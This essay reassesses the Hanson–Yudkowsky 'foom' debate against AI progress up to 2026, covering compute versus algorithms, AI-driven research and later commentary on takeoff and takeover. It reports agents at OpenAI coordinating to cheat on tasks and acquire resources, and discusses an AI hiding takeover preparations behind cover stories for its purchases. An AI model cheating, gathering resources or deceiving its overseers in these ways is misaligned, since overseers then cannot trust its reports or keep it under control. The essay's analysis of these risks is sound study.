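1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but that a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. That result could easily change. 1a3orn found five claims easy to judge and gave three to Hanson, but several commenters disputed two of those three, both about sharing. If those two went to Yudkowsky, he would lead four to one.

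The review also supports Hanson's advice to rely on concepts that have already yielded good predictions. Hanson used ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would converge and that projects would benefit from each other's advances. Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that computing power mattered little. But five or so results are not many for judging two methods, and Hanson's worst call, on Cyc, came from trusting a veteran AI researcher's experience.

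One commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, thought it was too early to judge most of the list. But he thought it was already clear that Yudkowsky had done better on how soon AI would come and how general its architectures would be, and that Hanson had done better on the importance of computing power, huge investments and large projects that sell their output to the world. In both cases, he thought the other had been badly wrong.

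Another commenter asked both men on Twitter how to read the old predictions, but the discussion under the review contains no answer from either. Yudkowsky had claimed in an earlier online discussion that he "came off better than Robin Hanson" when compared with how history went.

### Cyc and ems

Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought. He was right that knowledge would matter, since today's large language models know an enormous amount and depend on it. But he was wrong about where developers would get it. The models learn by predicting text, and as 1a3orn pointed out, their developers don't need Cyc.

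Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's em scenario less likely. Hanson had thought ems only somewhat more likely to come first, so this does not count much against him. The projections he relied on put emulation two to six decades after 2008, and even the earliest of those dates has not passed. His mistake was to accept the older researchers' view that AI was many decades off.

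Yudkowsky was also only partly right. In 2008 the two men recognised two routes to machine intelligence: writing it by hand and copying a brain. Developers of modern AI instead write a fairly short program that trains a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights. This resembles the plan Yudkowsky criticised in 2008, of running neural networks on powerful computers without understanding intelligence.

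### Sharing designs and sharing thoughts

Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as car designs had, and they did. 1a3orn noted that developers had settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, text and images. Developers can connect a language model to a vision model without great difficulty. They can even merge two image generators by averaging their weights, if the two share an architecture and training data.

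One commenter was very surprised by this verdict and would have given the point to Yudkowsky. He thought two language models could not exchange what they had learned unless one trained on the other's output. The commenter who was apparently Christiano agreed, adding that developers mostly retrain their systems and throw away a surprising amount of earlier work. Another commenter replied that averaging weights works for language models too, if the models start from the same weights and share the early part of their training. The first commenter thought this condition ruled out the vast majority of pairs of models.

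Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly discussing different things. People easily copy designs and training methods, but what one network has learned is hard to transfer to another that was trained separately. Yudkowsky's example of two AIs that each form their own concept of an apple concerned learned content, and it has held up fairly well. He also predicted that AIs would be unable to pass on changes to their "source code". If "source code" means the transformer design, he was wrong. One commenter argued that the term should mean the weights, since they hold the program that training has found, and an adjustment that helps one network is nearly useless to another.

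So far, the copying of methods has mattered more to whether growth stays local. Developers improve AI mainly by changing how they train it, and rivals can adopt or rediscover the same changes. That could change if individual AIs kept learning for long periods and their most valuable improvements were in weights that nobody else had.

### AlphaGo Zero and human knowledge

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go far better than any human without studying human games. By playing against itself for three days, it surpassed what people had learned over centuries. Yudkowsky wrote that the program had discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. As he understood Hanson's view, such knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains. He anticipated the objection that Go, unlike the world, is a closed system. If Hanson's side now wanted to rely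 on that difference, he said, they should write the assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that this was a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. His earlier writing supports him. In 2011 he wrote that the "vast and broad" abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from content and computing resources, a claim that doesn't cover a narrow ability like playing Go.

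1a3orn leaned towards Hanson if language models turn out to matter more for general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero. Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, and the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on data, more than it credits for architecture. 1a3orn also wrote that later programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 had needed human data to get started. That is doubtful for Dota 2, since OpenAI trained its agents by self-play from random weights, though its programmers designed the rewards and scripted some of the agents' choices.

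One commenter drew a different lesson from AlphaGo Zero, which had improved rapidly within its narrow domain without rewriting its own code. The commenter concluded that a fast rise might not require an AI good enough to do AI research, and argued that imitating human text would bring diminishing returns but learning through practice would not necessarily do so.

Developers have since combined imitation with practice. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, describes two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its average error is called the pretraining loss. Then, in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about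 the same. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining.

Hanson was therefore right that general AI would draw on a huge stock of human knowledge. He also expected the need for that knowledge to keep any one project from racing ahead, but it did little to slow anyone down. A company can now train a model on much of the world's writing in a single run, as Yudkowsky imagined when he wrote of an AI that learns by downloading the internet. That knowledge is also available to every large developer, which helps keep them close together, as Hanson expected.

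### Computing power and algorithms

In his boldest testable claim, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and maybe on one from 1996. He expected better algorithms to matter most, while Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously".

1a3orn thought Hanson's phrase described almost exactly how modern AI began. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012, used existing methods. It succeeded because it ran on graphics chips, which allowed it to be much larger. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in large training runs doubled every six months.

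Several commenters objected that algorithms had improved too, and one gave figures for the same eight years. By one measure, algorithms had become 44 times as efficient, a bigger improvement than the fall in the price of a calculation. But developers also spent far more money, so the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold, which is over thirteen doublings, compared with five and a half for algorithms. Another commenter thought the factor of 44 exaggerated the general progress in software.

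Another commenter thought people in 2008 would have got further with the scientific papers of the following decade than with a shipment of today's chips, because working out what to try takes more time than waiting for the computer. 1a3orn asked in reply what important advance had worked without a lot of computing power, and nobody in the exchange named one.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is better for Yudkowsky. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Such estimates compare models' abilities with the computing used to train them. Better software lets developers reach the same ability with less computing, so, as Epoch AI explains, a statistical analysis can separate the contributions of software and computing. Kaplan goes further and writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth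 in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, noticed the word "most" and suspected that Anthropic's largest models had used more. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to keep speeding up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

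None of this supports Yudkowsky's claim about running a mind on a desktop computer. Even at a generous hundred billion operations a second, a 2008 processor would take about 32 million years to perform the 10^26 operations used for training. This comparison is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky was talking about running a finished mind, which takes far less computation than training one. A commenter made this point in 2023, noting that people could already run a language model on a laptop. 1a3orn answered that such small models were much worse than the best ones and could not go on learning, whereas Yudkowsky had meant a human-level mind.

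Algorithms might still close the gap. If they became six times as efficient every year, and the gains applied to small computers as well as large ones, then after nine or ten more years a desktop from 2008 could do in one year the work that takes 10^26 operations today. But the gains may not apply to small computers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help only when developers have a lot of computing power. In Davidson's made-up example, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25.

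A technique like that makes the old question partly a matter of framing. If a company adopts it and also increases its computing power, the extra gain comes from the two changes together, and people can credit it to either. Asking whether a project with very little hardware can build a leading AI avoids this problem. No project has, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the evidence still favors Hanson on the claim that mattered for "a brain in a box in a basement".

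### Yudkowsky's concession

In September 2021, Yudkowsky admitted that he had misjudged deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He wrote that during the 2010s it had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued" to Hanson. He was replying to comments by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn on Yudkowsky's discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He gave deep learning's progress as an example of reality turning out more extreme than the part of a forecast he felt sure of.

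Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had been wrong because his position was too close to Hanson's. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalized more widely than he had argued was possible, and he thought Hanson would not have expected it to exist at all. He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without having a special part of the brain for it. 1a3orn searched the ebook of the debate for this argument and did not find it. The nearest passage compares narrow AIs to an economy that can make only toasters. It describes a human-level AI as having broad abilities, but not as having a simple design.

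Yudkowsky deserves some credit for expecting general systems. But he also expected that building them would require insight into how intelligence works, and researchers instead built them by enlarging networks whose workings they did not understand. The scale he proposed, with himself at one end and Hanson at the other, omits this mistake, so his error looks like only an excess of caution.

People differ on how many insights this took. 1a3orn cited a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. One commenter thought the same improvement came mainly from much more computing power, plus a lot of engineering, and expected that people would eventually describe it as "0 to 2 concrete insights". Unless someone says in advance what counts as an insight, the dispute over whether AI needs ten or thousands is more about how to describe progress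 than about the facts.

In the discussion with Tallinn, Yudkowsky separated two propositions that he had treated as one in 2008. The first is that an AI with enough ability will climb all the way to superintelligence. The second is that, before an AI reaches that level of ability, developers may get large gains just by enlarging their training runs. Tallinn had suggested calling the point of no return "the edge", and Yudkowsky called the period before it "a slide". He thought the edge should not be far above the human level and might be below it. He thought an AI as capable as John von Neumann that could think very fast, read its own source code and experiment on copies of itself would very likely be past the edge. He said he knew much less about the slide.

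This makes his position clearer but harder to test. Everything since 2008 may belong to the slide, so it can't refute his claims about the edge.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Hanson expected many competitors, none very far ahead. In November 2026, models from two rival companies, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places on an index that combines many tests of AI abilities, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

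Secrecy has not put Anthropic far ahead of OpenAI. IT之家 reports that AI labs usually hide how much computing power their training runs use, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If Anthropic is right, OpenAI must be learning Anthropic's methods, finding equivalent ones, or using more hardware to compensate.

However, rankings of released models may understate the real gaps. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements for its own models, including an unreleased one, and Mowshowitz noted a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2. A lead of a few months brings only some extra profit in ordinary competition, but it would be enough to win a takeoff that lasts weeks. Yudkowsky did not say that the leader would be far ahead before the takeoff began, so the present rivalry fits Hanson's picture of normal competition but does not show what would happen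 during one.

### AI that does AI research

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about what happens when AI begins to improve AI, and companies now publish figures on this. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

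The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company adds no computers, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If the company also quadruples its computers, progress is four times as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy those computers, so someone who ignores the purchase will give AI too much credit for the speedup.

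These figures don't fully fit either man's view. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected an AI below the threshold to gain almost nothing from improving itself. Today's models cannot design their successors alone, but they already do a good deal of the work. He had allowed for a period in which programmers keep improving an immature AI, but not for one in which the AI does a quarter of that work. On the other hand, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast by the standards of ordinary economic change. The gains also go first to the company that owns the model, which tends to keep progress local, as Yudkowsky described.

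Progress has also accelerated, though people disagree about when. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the institute's index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason step by step. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) dates the acceleration to February 2026. From 2022 until then, the logarithm of the model's prediction error on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year. It then began to fall by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

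The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the second break might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. But even if both breaks are real, the same years can look nearly flat on one measure and steep on the other, as one would expect from the trouble with units in Yudkowsky's growth equations. Yudkowsky said in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

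### What nobody can score yet

No AI, alone or with others, has gone from unremarkable to overwhelming in weeks, and in June 2026 Anthropic wrote of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". Hanson gave a sudden local takeoff a chance of less than 1%. Eighteen years without one is only weak evidence for his view, because neither he nor Yudkowsky gave a date. Someone who in 2008 gave it a 10% chance within a hundred years, with every year equally likely, should still give it a chance of about 8.4% in the remaining 82 years.

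Hanson's own large forecast is just as untested. He expected the world economy to double every few weeks after the next transition, and it has not begun to do so. No one yet knows, also, whether an AI's values would survive repeated redesign, or whether rivals would have time to react to a takeoff.

Yudkowsky doubted that programmers could push an AI smoothly past the human level while it lacked insight into its own workings, and this prediction is now close to being testable. Developers have spent years raising their models' abilities step by step, and the models now surpass most people at many tasks. But their abilities are uneven. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

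If developers move their models past that standard just as gradually, Yudkowsky will have been wrong about the approach to the edge. He could still reply that the models have more insight into themselves than he had in mind, since they can write and discuss the code that trains them. His phrase "lacked insight" allows this reply because he did not say in 2008 how to measure insight.

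## How later commentators described the two sides

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn scored the debate by going back to the ebook and citing it by page. Few other commentators have done this. Most describe the two men in a sentence or two while arguing about something else, and a reader who knows the debate only from these descriptions could easily conclude that Hanson expected little to happen and that Yudkowsky relied only on a hunch.

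### The debate rearranged by topic

Kaj Sotala wrote the longest later account. He posted a draft on LessWrong in 2012 as *A summary of the Hanson-Yudkowsky FOOM debate*, and the final version, *AI-Foom Debate Summary* (January 2013), is on pages 505 to 561 of the ebook. Sotala presents Yudkowsky's argument about optimization power and Hanson's objections to it, then Hanson's forecast and Yudkowsky's objections to that. He also includes material from the Jane Street debate. One reader who had struggled with the original posts found the draft very helpful.

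This order makes the arguments easier to follow but obscures when each man learned what the other thought. Hanson opened the main debate on 12 November 2008 with a post about an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve those tools. The summary presents this post, on page 534, as an objection to Yudkowsky's theory of recursion, which Yudkowsky did not set out in full until 1 December. Hanson spent much of November asking for that theory, but a reader of the summary will naturally assume he already knew it when he wrote the post.

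Sotala also leaves out that Yudkowsky had rejected the three-level ranking of innovations that Hanson attributed to him. On pages 530 and 531, Sotala reports Hanson's test of the ranking, but gives only Yudkowsky's point that a change in the speed of optimization may be hard to see in the historical record. As a result, Yudkowsky seems to be defending the ranking.

Sotala's summary also leaves out some of Hanson's caution. Hanson listed seven things on which he and Yudkowsky "seem to agree". Sotala lists six, omitting the one about people who say silly things, and writes that Hanson "establishes" the agreement (page 506). Hanson also wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to" put the chance of a sudden takeover above 10%. Sotala omits the "seems to" (page 507), so later writers who take the figure from the summary will not know that it was Hanson's guess at Yudkowsky's view.

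Sotala's summary almost entirely omits the quarrel over "total war". His overview mentions that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about calling the scenario "winner-take-all", but no section discusses this. That is understandable in a summary of arguments about AI, but readers miss one of the clearest cases of the two men answering different questions.

Sotala also changed one of the disputed words, "singularity". The draft had sections called "Hanson's Singularity scenario" and "Local or global singularity?", and one reader was amazed that "so many singularities had already happened", which was how Hanson used the word. The ebook replaces it with "intelligence explosion" in both headings, so Hanson's forecast of an economy of copied human minds appears under Good's term for machines that design better machines.

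Sotala mainly repeats the explanations Hanson and Yudkowsky gave in December 2008 of what divided them most: locality (page 554), Yudkowsky's complaint about closed boxes (page 557), and architecture versus content (page 559). He doesn't choose among these explanations, and concludes that the two men failed to agree.

The ebook includes no reply to the summary from either man, but just before the summary it prints a February 2013 post in which Hanson corrected one reading of his position. The post appeared three weeks after the date on Sotala's final version. Hanson wrote that his warning against "unvetted" abstractions did not mean that one analogy was true and all others false. He preferred concepts that a large intellectual community had found useful on related problems, and he thought most of the concepts for this subject should come from the study of economic growth, so it is incomplete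 to describe him as simply extending a trend.

### Induction, deduction and a word processor

Häggström called Sotala's summary competent and fair but thought it added very little to the debate. His own *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* contrasts the two men's styles of thinking. Hanson relies more on induction, extending past trends, while Yudkowsky is readier to combine explanations of how things work and deduce something nobody has seen. Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book. As a statistician, he was not much persuaded by Hanson's growth modes, because there are so few of them and so little explanation of why the pattern should continue.

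The contrast fits Hanson's argument from growth modes well, but not the dispute over locality, where he argued from causes. And Yudkowsky relied on a historical pattern when he argued from human evolution.

Häggström also had doubts about Yudkowsky's arguments. In one post, Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have never seen intelligence arguing about what the first humans might do, and the sceptic is badly wrong. Häggström enjoyed the post, but it reminded him of cranks who point out that people laughed at Galileo too. He was also unsure whether Yudkowsky had answered the example of Engelbart. A word processor helps people do research, including research on better word processors, but it has not set off an intelligence explosion. Häggström supposed that writing takes up 2% of research and that the work inside an AI's mind might make up 90%. He asked whether this is really a difference in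 kind rather than degree.

A formula that Sotala applies to the debate on page 551 helps to answer this. Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction *f* of the work goes *n* times as fast, the whole job goes

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

times as fast.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole job if that share goes 10 times as fast | Upper limit, however fast that share goes |
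|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times as fast | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

An AI that does 90% of research contributes far more than a tool that does 2%, but the remaining tenth still limits the gain to a factor of ten. To go further, the AI must also take over the work it had left to others. Häggström considered this reply and asked why it wouldn't apply to word processors too. One answer is that a word processor cannot do the other 98% of research, whereas a machine with general abilities might learn to do the other 10%. If that answer is right, Yudkowsky's case depends on how general the AI is, as well as on its ability to rewrite itself.

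### Caplan's conditional agreement

Writing on the economics site Econlib in 2013, Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places, without a foom that gave the first mover a dramatic advantage. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. He summed up Yudkowsky's position as "This time it's different" and his own as "I'll believe it when I see it". Caplan thought observation a better guide than imagination, and he observed that clever adults don't get cleverer with age, even if they devote their lives to studying intelligence. He added that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

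One commenter called Caplan's arguments "uncharacteristically silly" and pointed out that his observation does not count against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's theory predicts that clever people will stay about as clever as they were, because they cannot redesign their own brains. The commenter also replied that if the process levels off, it might do so only at a level far beyond ours.

Other commenters claimed that people do raise their own intelligence, for example with pencil and paper, computers or better study habits. Stephen Diamond, one of the last to comment, noticed that these two groups of critics contradicted each other. He thought Caplan had refuted the second group, and that the same reasons had led many people to think superintelligence was inevitable. His criticism applies more to some of Yudkowsky's readers than to Yudkowsky himself.

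### From "local" to "fast"

Hanson continued to object to the idea that an intelligence explosion would be local. In 2014, after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote a post called *I Still Don't Get Foom*. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but he could not see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could learn to innovate faster than everyone else combined, when everyone else was already trying.

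Over the next few years the argument turned to speed. In 2018 Paul Christiano wrote that he expected a "slow" takeoff, in which world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this takeoff would transform the economy, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate. Yudkowsky expected much less economic warning. He and Christiano argued about such questions at length in 2021, and others were still discussing their exchange in 2022.

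Christiano's test measures the output of the whole world, so it can't show whether one project has pulled ahead. It may even classify both Hanson's global transition and Yudkowsky's local one as fast takeoffs. Suppose an economy that doubles every 15 years gives way to one that doubles every two weeks, as abruptly as Hanson found that farming arrived. In his formula, the new economy's weight in the total would rise from 1% to 99% in about eleven weeks. Output would have grown by only about 20% in the four years before that, so the first one-year doubling would come without a four-year doubling before it, which the test counts as a fast takeoff.

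Locality came back into this later debate as a consequence of speed. People argued that if takeoff is slow, the outcome will depend less on any one actor and more on ordinary competition. One critic of Christiano's view used Go to show how much smoothness depends on the observer. Someone measuring playing strength inside DeepMind from 2014 to 2018 would have seen a continuous curve, while everyone outside saw sudden jumps. Hanson had been asking in 2008 how long one team could keep such progress to itself.

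Later commentary neglected the evidence Hanson had offered on who gains from a great transition, though Sotala sets it out on pages 538 to 540. The first humans replaced their rivals almost completely. When farming spread to Europe, Africa and Bali, incoming farmers seem to have supplied only about 20 to 50% of the later population, because local people also learned to farm. Industry gave its pioneers a still smaller advantage. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubted that more than half of the people alive now descend from them. He put the gain in descendants at less than 2.5 times (half divided by 18% is nearer 2.8). He attributed the shrinking advantage to better sharing of information and the growing dependence of regions on one another.

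These figures concern locality and provide almost no evidence about speed. A short list of transitions is weak evidence about the next one, as Häggström said of the growth modes. But anyone who thinks a single AI project might take over the world still needs to explain why the trend would reverse.

Yudkowsky's explanation also received less attention over time. He suggested that nanotechnology might let one group make everything it needs on site, so that its improvements would no longer depend on suppliers. Hanson replied that nothing makes production more local as technology advances. The cost of a plant for bulk materials rises roughly with the two-thirds power of its output, so a plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much. That favours a few big plants, while transport costs and the demand for variety favour many small ones. Hanson argued that an AI that still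 needed suppliers would find it harder to build the means of a takeover unnoticed. Yudkowsky thought it could invent cover stories for its purchases.

### The quarrel over Quillette and a book about doom

In 2023 Hanson wrote an article for the magazine Quillette about which fears of AI are reasonable, and a LessWrong contributor posted a critical response. One reader complained of "a whole lot of talking-past" between Hanson and the site's members. Another accused Hanson and his critic of deliberately misunderstanding each other. The critic reasonably asked where this had happened, since a charge of talking past someone means little without a passage to check.

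The first reader also complained that another recent LessWrong post repeated points Hanson had been making for decades but didn't mention him. Someone replied that the post called for biological humans, perhaps enhanced by machines, to stay in control, whereas Hanson's future ended with only digital emulations. By then readers were arguing more about which descendants they would accept than about how one AI might take over.

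Hanson himself had moved the argument in that direction in his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. He treated AI as a case of conflict between generations and argued that controlling the values of future AIs would require either every team to agree on good values or the first successful team to stop all the others. Wary of the power this would take, he called the approach "value totalitarianism", though he conceded that it deserved consideration. The person who posted the comment online was confident that Muehlhauser and Salamon would not endorse this description of them.

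Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarized the book's core argument in his own words. He wrote that training an AI tells people little about what it will want once it is far more powerful, and that it will kill them to achieve most of the things it could want. He ended the summary with "QED". When somebody reposted the review on another forum, a reader thought Yudkowsky and Soares had written "QED" and accused them of using a term from mathematical proof to sound rigorous. The reader apologized after someone explained that the word was Hanson's.

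Hanson's main objection was that the same argument would apply to human descendants. They will also change, through culture and selection, in ways nobody can predict, so they too would lack joy and kill anyone weaker. He also doubted that "one can predict nothing at all" from how a mind was trained. His own summary of the argument makes a weaker claim, that people can predict "little" from training. The passages he quotes from the book call an AI's mature preferences "practically impossible to predict", which is closer to the stronger claim. A reader replied that the book denies only that people can predict the details. Hanson answered that if people could predict the broad features, they could make AIs whose values had broad features they liked.

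A reply under the original review was evidently written by one of the book's two authors, since Hanson's response to it used the words "Your book". The reply compared values to the design of an engine. Most ways of putting iron together do not make an engine, and random changes to a good design will ruin it, but an engineer who understands engines can change one without breaking it. Hanson asked whether such informed changes were more feasible for human descendants than for AIs. This time they were both discussing the same factual question.

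Speed had become a side issue in this exchange, though Hanson's objections still depended on it. Some people had told Hanson that AIs differ from other descendants because their values might change faster. He answered that he did not see why clock time should matter more than how fast the main creatures involved experience events. In 2008, Yudkowsky had been the one arguing that a week is short only by human standards. But clock time matters to the people who would be alive at the time. Hanson also suggested that people might have a long period in which to react to AIs' behaviour and reward what they liked, and a takeoff of weeks would rule that out.

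Another review of the book, Clara Collier's "More Was Possible" in the magazine *Asterisk*, traces the book's story to mailing lists, papers and blogs from about 2005 to 2008. As she tells it, foom warps an AI's values beyond recognition whatever its makers intended, the result is extinction, and "our only hope is not to try". Yudkowsky did not hold that last view during the debate, when he still hoped that somebody would build a Friendly AI.

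### "Foom" in 2026

By 2026 "foom" often meant just a fast takeoff. The economics blogger Noah Smith treats the two terms as equivalent in his introduction to the guest article *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026). Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and futurist, describes the theorized explosion as a surge to superintelligence within a year, months or even days. He doesn't say that one system must outgrow the others.

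Naam estimates from the best current data that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. If its strength works like *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor example, then *k* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and each gain leads to a total of only 1.11 to 1.25 gains once all the later rounds are counted. He says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate bears directly on Yudkowsky's claim about recursion, but the strength of the loop doesn't determine whether one company pulls ahead or a whole industry accelerates together.

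Two months later, Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, described an AI that becomes godlike almost immediately after crossing some threshold. He wrote that nearly every discussion of AI safety he came across centred on this sort of event, and he doubted that it was the right one to discuss. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, listed three views common among people who work on AI safety: that AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world very fast.

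That list also omits locality, and Hanson could have accepted part of the list in 2008. An economy that doubles every few weeks would change far faster than in Williams's example of a century of technological progress in a decade. Hanson would have disagreed about the date, since he thought progress so far did not suggest such rapid change within the next few decades.

The date has become a main point of dispute. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed most about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%, a gap that both men thought was not very large. Their odds differ by a factor of at least four, compared with more than eleven for the figures Hanson gave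 in 2008.

Yudkowsky's recent writing also puts less weight on one project's lead. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the danger that he co-wrote, makes five key points. They concern whether AI stops at the human level, whether it will pursue goals, whether those will be the wrong goals, how dangerous that would be, and what governments can do. The claim that a single AI will outgrow the rest is not among them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) described swarms of AI agents at OpenAI that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These agents were local in the sense that they belonged to one company, but they were many agents rather than a single mind.

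### Four common descriptions

Commentators most often describe Hanson as expecting slow change, and Caplan's "gradual and decentralized" is a mild form of that description. Sotala also writes that in Hanson's models development is "interdependent and gradual" (page 526). This is right about how improvements spread, since Hanson expected many projects to share them and none to leap far ahead. But Sotala notes on page 506 that the process could be "pretty fast", and page 557 gives the rate as a doubling every month. An economy that doubled monthly would be about 4,100 times as large after a year. That is slow compared with Yudkowsky's hours and weeks, but much faster than any growth people have lived through.

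In the title of *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Richard Hanania comes close to saying that Hanson saw no risk in AI. He calls Hanson much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, because Hanson doesn't guarantee that anything will happen in our lifetimes and expects machines that have something in common with us. The comparison is fair, but the same passage refers to a time when "we lose control" and describes the machines as our "deformed and misshapen descendants". In the debate, Hanson had described machine intelligence as a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk (page 506), though he thought one particular disaster very unlikely.

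Caplan also implies that Yudkowsky offered only intuition when he contrasts observation with imagination. Yudkowsky admitted that he could draw only loose, qualitative conclusions (page 533), and he had no measurement of how much a mind gains by improving itself. But he gave reasons that people can check, drawn from the pace of human evolution (page 518), growth equations (page 521), and the compiler and Eurisko (pages 521 and 522). Some of this evidence was thin, as Hanson complained, but people can correct it in a way they can't correct a bare intuition.

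The last description, that Yudkowsky gave a date for disaster, has a basis outside the debate. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) reminded Guardian readers that Yudkowsky had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadariメant this as a warning about failed prophecies, but allowed that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed forecast counts against Yudkowsky's record, but it was about nanotechnology and he did not rely on it in 2008. The closest the debate came to a date was a point of agreement Hanson listed, that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century (page 507).

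In 2025 Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, wrote that they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Yudkowsky's best-known figure from the debate, "less than a week" (page 558), refers to how long a takeoff might last once it had begun, not to when it would begin.
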